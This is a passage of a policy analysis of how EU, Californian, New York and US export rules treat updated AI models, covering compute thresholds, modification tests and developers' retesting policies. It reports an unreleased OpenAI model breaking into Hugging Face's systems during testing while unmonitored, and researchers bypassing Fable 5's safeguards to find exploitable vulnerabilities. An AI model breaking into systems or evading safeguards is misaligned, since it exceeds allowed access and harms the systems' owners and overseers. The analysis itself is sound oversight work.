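A developer therefore has to keep checking a model's classification for as long as it trains the model. The developer could still dispute this in court, because recital 111 counts training "prior to deployment". The Commission quotes the recital in its annex but doesn't explain how it fits with counting compute after release. It also doesn't explain whether the new duties extend to older snapshots still on sale. They probably do, since the Commission considers all versions one model.

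### A cheap update with a large effect

Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and an update adds 10^23 FLOP and raises the share of software problems the model solves from 45% to 70%. The new total is 5.1 × 10^24, about half the threshold. The developer has to revise its documentation but doesn't have to notify the Commission. If it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, it may be exempt from the documentation duty too. DeepSeek's updates to V3 followed a similar pattern.

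In principle, the model could enter the systemic-risk class on capability alone. The Act's criterion is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. But the Act leaves the Commission to specify how to measure capabilities. Unless the Commission adds other benchmarks, a developer must notify it only when a model meets one of the compute tests.

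The Commission can instead designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission's criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The systemic-risk duties begin when the developer learns of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new and detailed reasons.

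For designation to work, the Commission has to find out that the update made the model much more capable. It has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, but it could not demand information from developers or evaluate their models itself until 2 August 2026. Until then, it relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

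A gain in capability does require a new notification in one situation. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is still well behind the most advanced ones. It must provide evidence, such as benchmark results, and can't use its safeguards as part of the argument. Its systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the request. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class, but the developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

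Suppose a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP receives an exemption because it does poorly at coding and science. An update that uses little compute then brings its results close to those of the leading models. The developer has to notify the Commission, which can withdraw the exemption. A developer whose model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could make the same update without notifying anyone, because that model never needed an exemption. Even the exempted model could improve a lot without losing its exemption, because the Commission compares it with the "most advanced models" and expects their level to change as capabilities increase.

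### The same modification by a developer and an outsider

The European Commission has a separate rule for downstream modifiers, companies that train someone else's model further. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, and so legally responsible for it, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

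Take a systemic-risk model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 6.7 × 10^24:

| Added compute | If the developer adds it | If an outsider adds it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 (25%) | Same model, existing duties continue | The outsider normally does not become a provider |
| 8 × 10^24 (40%) | Same model, existing duties continue | The outsider becomes a provider and must notify the Commission |

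With the larger modification, the two companies could produce identical weights and still have different duties. The developer does not have to notify again, but the outsider has to notify within two weeks and take on the systemic-risk duties. The outsider's documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the modification. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else would change the risks. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, both companies may have duties afterwards.

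An outsider often can't find out how much compute went into a closed model. If the outsider can't estimate the figure either, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a systemic-risk model. For any other general-purpose model, it uses 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 FLOP it uses to identify such models. The smaller modification in the example used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would then make the outsider a provider. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it may be unclear which of them modified the model, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

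The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of text takes more compute in a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. DeepSeek's 2025 updates to V3 together added only about a fifth to V3's compute, so an outsider that had made them all would not have become a provider under this test. The guidelines allow a change to count as significant at a lower amount of compute, but in a shorter summary the Commission presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

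The one-third test can also conflict with the 10^25 threshold. Suppose an outsider adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. If the original developer had made that update, it would have to notify the Commission. But the outsider has added only 17%, so it normally isn't a provider and apparently doesn't have to notify anyone.

The test is also easier to stay under because, for models outside the systemic-risk class, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights, which seems to leave out the generation of training data. An outsider that relied on reinforcement learning could therefore use more than a third of the original compute in total without becoming a provider. The Commission also doesn't explain whether several modifications by the same outsider add up, so splitting the work into smaller modifications might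 keep an outsider under the threshold.

### Models released before August 2025

The AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring a general-purpose model into compliance if they placed it on the EU market before 2 August 2025. According to the guidelines, this deadline covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A version released in 2026 can therefore have the 2027 deadline if its developer built it from the same base as a version that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

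DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, but its base goes back to V3, released a year earlier. Assuming V3 was on the EU market by August 2025, V3.2 has until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that pre-trained a weaker model from scratch and released it on the same day as V3.2 would have had to comply immediately. The deadline depends on the date of first release, so a model trained in early 2025 but first released that September gets no extra time. For a closed model, the developer may be the only one who knows whether a new version has an old base, which makes developers' declarations important.

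An older model also seems to keep its August 2027 deadline if an update in 2026 takes its training compute past 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would then have no enforceable duty to notify the Commission until that deadline, even though the model would already be in the class the Act treats as most dangerous.

Companies that modify another developer's model may not get the same extension. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply immediately to a company that significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025, at least for the modified model, but warns that this may not be straightforward in practice. If the firm is right, such a company could have to comply two years earlier than the original developer would for doing the same training.

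The EU did not change these rules when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in regulated products, but it did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which cover classification, notification and the duties of model developers, or the deadline for older general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives 2 August 2027 as the date when the Act applies to those models. The Commission also does not appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), whose download page in May 2026 listed only the July 2025 text.

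The Omnibus is stricter about updates to high-risk systems. A system on the market before the rules apply is generally exempt, but loses the exemption if its design changes significantly. The difference is partly justified because most of those exemptions have no end date, while every older general-purpose model must comply by August 2027. But models that improve as quickly as DeepSeek's did could change a lot in two years.

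### Whether the definition is too broad

The main advantage of the Commission's definition is that a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing training among several releases. It is also fairly easy to apply, because a developer knows whether it has done a new large pre-training run but could argue indefinitely about whether an update was significant enough to create a new model. A company that releases a new snapshot every month can also maintain one set of documents and one continuing risk assessment for all of them.

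The drawback is that a developer can make a major update without having to take any formal step. If a much stronger version counted as a new model, its developer would have to notify the Commission whenever the version's total training compute was above the threshold. Under the lifecycle rule, the Commission may have to learn about the update from the developer's documentation, informal contacts or the press. It has told developers that don't follow the Code of Practice to expect more requests for information, including about modifications, and these requests may help it find out about updates.

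Applying the one-third test to developers as well as outsiders would remove the unequal treatment, but it would miss many important updates, including DeepSeek's. The lifecycle rule may work well enough for a model already in the systemic-risk class, because the developer has to keep assessing the model's risks whether or not an update counts as a new model. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, the developer has no such duty in practice until the Commission notices the improvement and designates the model.

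## 2025 to 2026: when developers test a model again

The European Commission treats later versions as the same model, so a developer that updates a systemic-risk model usually doesn't have to submit a new notification, though it must keep assessing the model's risks. The Commission left the details to the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. The largest developers also have their own safety policies, with different rules about when to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities.

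### Light tests and full assessments under the EU Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe two levels of testing in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. At the lighter level, the developer runs quick, often automated tests at points before and after release that it chooses in advance. It can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and with what tools.

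The second level is a full assessment. The developer identifies the model's risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. Every full assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The developer can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

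The developer sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. If the developer has reason to believe that something has seriously weakened the argument, it must do another full assessment and update the report. Possible causes include further post-training, new tools, more computation per answer, a serious incident or better testing methods.

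Suppose a developer releases a systemic-risk model on 2 February 2026. It argues in its report that the cyberattack risk is acceptable because the model solves only 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and that the argument would fail at 50%. It then trains the model further on software problems:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 April | The developer starts training the update |
| 11 May | A planned light test halfway through gives a score of 37% |
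| 29 May | A light test at the end of training gives 52%, above the limit in the report |
| 1 to 26 June | Internal and outside testers run full evaluations, using strong scaffolds and a version with few safeguards |
| 29 June to 10 July | The developer judges the risk unacceptable, limits some features to vetted customers and assesses the model again |
| 13 July | The developer approves the updated report and releases the update |
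| 20 July | Deadline for giving the AI Office the updated report |

The four weeks in June follow the Code's guidance that 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The developer must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the update, but it has five business days after approving the report to send it to the AI Office. The Office may first see the report a week after customers start using the model, and the Office's approval isn't required. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, as long as it sends a shorter one promptly.

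If the test on 29 May had given 42%, the developer might have decided that its argument still held and released the update without a new assessment. But developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, in this case by 2 August, unless the model has not changed since the last report, the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

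### The lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer" models

To use this last exception, the developer compares the new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no other known difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

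A developer doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for such a model, give outside researchers free access to it after release, or publish a summary of its report. In the example, a cheaper version that scored 28% on the hacking tasks might qualify. The update that scored 52% would not qualify for the risk of cyberattacks, but it might for the risk of biological weapons if its biology scores had not risen.

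*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this provision as broad. Its main limit is that the reference model must either predate the Code or have completed a full assessment. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to justify each version by comparing it with a predecessor that skipped part of the process, although the Code doesn't explicitly rule this out. If a reference model turns out to be unsuitable, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped.

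### Are fixed intervals just paperwork?

While the Code was still a draft, an industry submission objected to six-monthly assessments of whether companies had adequate safety procedures and followed them. It argued that fixed intervals had nothing to do with risk and would divert safety researchers into writing redundant documents. It proposed that developers instead report major shifts in a model's risks. The final Code requires this assessment once a year, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the procedures.

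The objection is weaker for Model Reports, which kept the six-month interval. A developer doesn't have to update the report if the model hasn't changed, and if it has, the developer can reuse the parts that still apply. If reports were due only after a major shift, developers would decide what counts as major, perhaps without running the tests needed to tell. Six months is arguably too long for some products, since OpenAI made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in about a year.

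OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, adapts these rules with small changes that give OpenAI more discretion. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are all unchanged. OpenAI commits only to deciding every six months whether an update is needed, and considers it unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially changed". If a new version had the same capabilities but a stronger tendency to deceive, the Code would require an updated report, but OpenAI's framework might require one only if the company recognised that the change had undermined its safety argument.

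### Effective compute and the companies' own triggers

The companies' early policies had numerical triggers based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency,

where efficiency is how many times more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same capability. In an example from Anthropic, compute and efficiency both triple, so effective compute grows ninefold.

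Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain can serve as the efficiency term for a post-training update. If an update adds 1% to training compute and has a gain of 5 on programming, effective compute for programming rises about fivefold (1.01 × 5 ≈ 5.05). Effective compute rises only 1% on a test that the update doesn't affect. Whether the update reaches a fourfold trigger therefore depends on the test.

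All three of the largest American developers have since replaced these triggers:

| Developer | Earlier triggers | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months. 2024: a fourfold rise on risk-related tests, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | February 2026: regular reports on the risks of its models |
| OpenAI | 2023: a twofold rise in effective compute | April 2025: each new frontier model, and updates that might reach a dangerous level of capability |
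| Google DeepMind | 2024: a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | February 2025: regular tests with an early-warning level |

Anthropic's February 2026 policy relies mainly on elapsed time to determine when to test a model again. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, every three to six months according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the policy as a substantial update of the previous one, in which Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, identifies flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

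A Risk Report can cover several models at once, which suits a company that releases updates often. However, a version released just after one report may be covered only by separate tests until the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also discusses unreleased models and the review that takes place before staff start using a new model. Anthropic still uses effective compute to measure the pace of the whole field. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, progress at double that rate would mean 81-fold growth, because two years of progress would fit into one.

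OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and any updated version that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. It also covers smaller updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which OpenAI can discover only by testing them. OpenAI therefore relies on automated tests that it can run often. It says it needs them partly because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, and so release them more often.

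Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each dangerous level of capability. The gap should be wide enough that a model below the alert level in one round of tests will not reach the dangerous level before the next round. The faster updates improve the model between rounds, the wider the gap needs to be.

### Tests and delays in 2026

The most consequential tests of 2026 took place before release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber capability in its framework. The company confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra.

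Tests triggered by a model's release would have come too late for another problem that summer. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because the company underestimated its abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, keeping its largest planned run on hold, and requiring monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

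In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such a rule would apply to post-training updates well before their release.

Developers that retest a model only when its capabilities increase could miss a version that behaves worse without being more capable. OpenAI's rule of testing every frontier model before release avoids this problem if the tests also cover alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

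In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during use by staff, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. OpenAI has also updated its safety documents after a model's release. In September, OpenAI (2026) revised some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, which gives later models a fairer baseline. A week later, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

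Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the delay could be extended if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause in training show that developers sometimes hold back voluntarily. They are weaker evidence about how developers treat small updates, because they involved prominent models that were likely to receive close attention anyway.

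### Small updates that add up

A series of small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a full assessment. Suppose the trigger is a fourfold rise in effective compute, and each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5:

| Update | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
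| Third | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Fourth | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| Fifth | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |
| Sixth | 1.5 times | 11.4 times |

A developer that compares each update with the last fully tested version reaches the trigger at the fourth update, while one that compares it with the previous version never does, even after an elevenfold rise. Anthropic's 2024 policy used the last fully tested model for comparison, which was the better choice. Comparing successive versions, as the US and UK institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measures the change from one update but not the total change since the model's last full assessment.

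Statistical noise causes a similar problem for benchmark scores. On a test with 500 questions, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 3.2 points. An update that adds three points is hard to distinguish from no change, and a developer could call it negligible. Five such updates would add 15 points, far more than chance would explain. If the developer compared each update with the same reference model, it would probably notice by the third update, when the gain reaches nine points. The Code's requirement that a reference model be fully assessed is therefore an important protection, although a model released before the Code can serve as a reference without meeting it.

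Better scaffolds can also make a model more capable without further training or a new release. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available and treats the results as a lower bound on what users might achieve. The Code requires a safety margin for later improvements and lists new tools among the reasons to update a report. Under both approaches, the developer still has to notice when an outsider's scaffold has made its model more capable.

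These gains can add up. Suppose a model scores 40% in its full assessment and would be dangerous at 60%. Two updates then add six points each, and a new scaffold adds ten. Each change closes at most half of the 20-point gap, but together they bring the score to 62%. The developer would discover this only by testing the latest version with the new scaffold and comparing the result with the 60% threshold.

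## 2025 to 2026: American rules for modified and named models

American developers' policies on retesting updated models were voluntary until California passed SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models based on training compute and require a new report when a developer substantially modifies a covered model. The federal government, by contrast, restricted two models by name in June 2026.

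### Later training counts in California

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. A released model can therefore become a frontier model through updates alone. The 2023 executive order had left open whether this could happen.

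The law gives much less detail than the European Commission's guidelines on how to count compute. Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting weights. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning for a model that has already used 9 × 10^25, and 60% of the new compute goes into attempts. Counting everything gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, while leaving out the attempts gives 9.8 × 10^25, which is below it. Counting everything is the more natural reading, since the model can't learn from attempts it hasn't made, but a developer this close to the threshold would have a reason to argue for leaving them out.

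### Who decides what is "substantially modified"

Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way for the public to contact the developer. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The state doesn't have to approve the report.

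SB 53 does not define "substantially". Instead, a large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same requirement in New York's law.

California already required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data when they release a system or a "substantial modification" to one, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. That earlier law, AB 2013, defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53 does not adopt this definition for frontier models.

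If developers make the decision, similar updates could be treated very differently. The October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be substantial under almost any test based on coding ability, but Anthropic concluded that it needed no full assessment under the company's own test of effective compute and elapsed time. A developer could write either kind of test into its framework.

A published test constrains the developer somewhat, because SB 53 requires large developers to implement their frameworks as well as write them. Outsiders can also compare one company's test with another's. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

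### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

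New York's original RAISE Act covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The amended version replaces this two-part test with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

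New York's duty to report on updates is also close to California's. The law firm Davis Polk notes that it applies to every frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially modified model, with heavier requirements for large developers. New York differs mainly in its rules on incidents, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. It also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which the department could perhaps use to define "substantially modified". Without such a definition, New York's large developers will set their own tests for it, as California's do.

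### One model, two kinds of update

Consider a general-purpose model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Its developer could put it through a long round of reinforcement learning, or through a short one that uses 1% as much compute as the original training but greatly improves its programming:

| Version | Total compute | California, since January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
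| First release | 9 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| After 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Frontier model, report due by release | Frontier model, report due by release |
| After 9 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning | 9.09 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |

The long round brings the model under both laws, even if the model becomes barely more capable. California requires the developer to publish a report with the updated version. New York does too if the developer releases that version in 2027, but if the release is in December 2026, New York's requirement apparently begins only with the next new or substantially modified version.

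In California, the better reading is that the update creates a new frontier model, so the developer has to report on it whether or not the change is substantial. The developer might argue that no report is due there either, because the first release wasn't a frontier model, so the update doesn't modify one, and an update isn't a "new" model. That argument would defeat the purpose of counting later training.

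The outcome is less clear if one company trains the model and another does the reinforcement learning. The finished model exceeds 10^26 operations, but neither company has used that much compute itself. The second company would not normally become a provider under the EU's one-third test either, because it added only 22% to the original compute.

The short round leaves the model outside both laws however much it improves, just as an update that uses little compute can leave a model below the EU's threshold. Even after a year of updates, DeepSeek's V3.2 had used only about a twenty-fifth of the compute needed to fall under either law. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

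If a developer applied the same short round to a model that had already used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, compute would no longer matter. The developer would have to publish a new report if the improvement made the version "substantially modified" under the developer's own test.

### June 2026: restrictions on two named models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was offered only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

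On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

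The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code.

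Restricting two models did little to limit access to the specific abilities in Amazon's report. The order makes more sense as a response to the other abilities a bypass might release, because the underlying model was better at hacking than any of the others. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique had exposed none of those stronger abilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, gives a similar account in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. She says the researchers asked the model to "fix this code" and then did several steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

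The legal basis was also weak. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a worldwide restriction under the military-intelligence rule had no precedent. The department had also advised in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt "releases" a model, since the user never sees its weights or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

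On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) left Fable 5 restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first because the government could choose who used it. A rule based on training compute could not have treated the two differently, since they had the same underlying model.

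Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The main fix Anthropic described was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic did not have to retrain the underlying model to add it.

### Did the order cover later versions?

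Bloomberg published the order on 16 June, but the passages quoted from it do not make clear whether it covered retrained models. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes it as covering "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Mowshowitz quotes it as requiring a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models". Neither phrase mentions modified or successor versions. The second could include every version in the two families, though it is probably shorthand for the first.

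The question could have come up in practice within weeks. In late June, *The Once and Future Fable 4* passed on a report that Anthropic had finished training a more capable Mythos while the controls were still in place. The order restricted exports and access, so Anthropic could still train a successor, though losing the use of Mythos 5 may have slowed the work. If Anthropic had tried to release the new model, the government could have claimed that the order already covered it or sent another letter.

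Anthropic released versions 5.1 and 5.2 after the controls had ended, so neither needed a licence under the June order. In the announcement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew "the controls in the June 12 letter" and said that the "Mythos or Fable models" no longer needed a licence. Later versions were either included in that phrase, and so no longer needed a licence, or had never been covered by the order.

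Anthropic's commitments cover more than the order did. The letter lifting the controls is known only from press extracts, which omit some of its terms. *The Trump Administration Is Lifting Its Export Controls* (Lowell, 2026) quotes a promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The government could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

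"Future models" clearly includes successors and probably includes retrained versions with new numbers. But an agreement to work on protocols does not require approval for every update. Anthropic says it promised to give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The published promise does not specify how large the advance must be. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 were covered only if they met that standard, and a new version number does not show that they did.

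### How an update could escape each rule

The two state laws and the June order identify a model in three ways, each of which an update could escape:

| The rule applies because of | Example | An update that could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | The 10^26 threshold in California and New York | A cheap update that greatly improves a model below the threshold |
| Substantial change | New reports on models above that threshold | Several small updates, none of them substantial by the developer's test |
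| Name | The June 2026 order | A retrained version with a new name |

A developer might stay under the compute threshold without intending to, because a short round of reinforcement learning is the cheapest way to improve its product. Better scaffolds don't count toward the threshold.

A rule based on substantial change could cover updates that take little compute, but California and New York apply theirs only to models already above 10^26 operations. Even for those models, small gains can add up without a new report unless the developer compares each version with the last one it reported on. The laws also refer to a modified version of the model, so a developer could argue that adding tools or allowing a longer thinking time doesn't create a modified version if the weights stay the same.

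A model's name is the easiest thing about it to change. Anthropic was already selling one underlying model under two names, and Commerce had to list both. But the government can respond quickly. It restricted Fable 5 three days after release, and it could have named a successor just as fast if it had learned that the successor posed the same risk. It can also put pressure on developers without a formal order. That same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

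That speed comes from leaving the decision to officials, who don't have to tell other developers what would lead to a similar order. The *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, raised this concern six days after the order, warning that action against "a single AI model" had important implications for the rest of the industry. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control based on technical parameters. If those parameters measured hacking ability, the control could cover a renamed model or a cheaply improved one, but someone would have to test each update against them.

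## 2026: which releases developers declare to be new models

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identified models by name. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is new if it comes from a new large pre-training run, and for a closed model usually only the developer knows whether there has been one. Since mid-2026, OpenAI has disclosed some of this information in documents written mainly for copyright holders.

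The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, and completed summaries include the date a model reached the EU market and any earlier model it depends on. A developer that keeps training a model after release must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. One summary can cover several versions only if its contents would be the same for all of them, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) explains.

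Developers have had to publish a summary of training content for new models since 2 August 2025, but the largest developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from major providers. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none in March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Most of the summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

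### OpenAI's declared models

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2, on the EU market since 11 December 2025, "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". It adds that its information about training data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also state that these models are not modifications or fine-tunes of prior models. GPT-5.5 reached the EU on 23 April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

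If OpenAI uses "lifecycle" in the Commission's sense, each of these three models began with its own large pre-training run. OpenAI does not say this directly, and it could instead have heavily retrained an older base model. The declarations still give more information than OpenAI's launch announcements for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They are also fairly credible, because a developer that calls a model new gives up any claim to the August 2027 deadline for older models.

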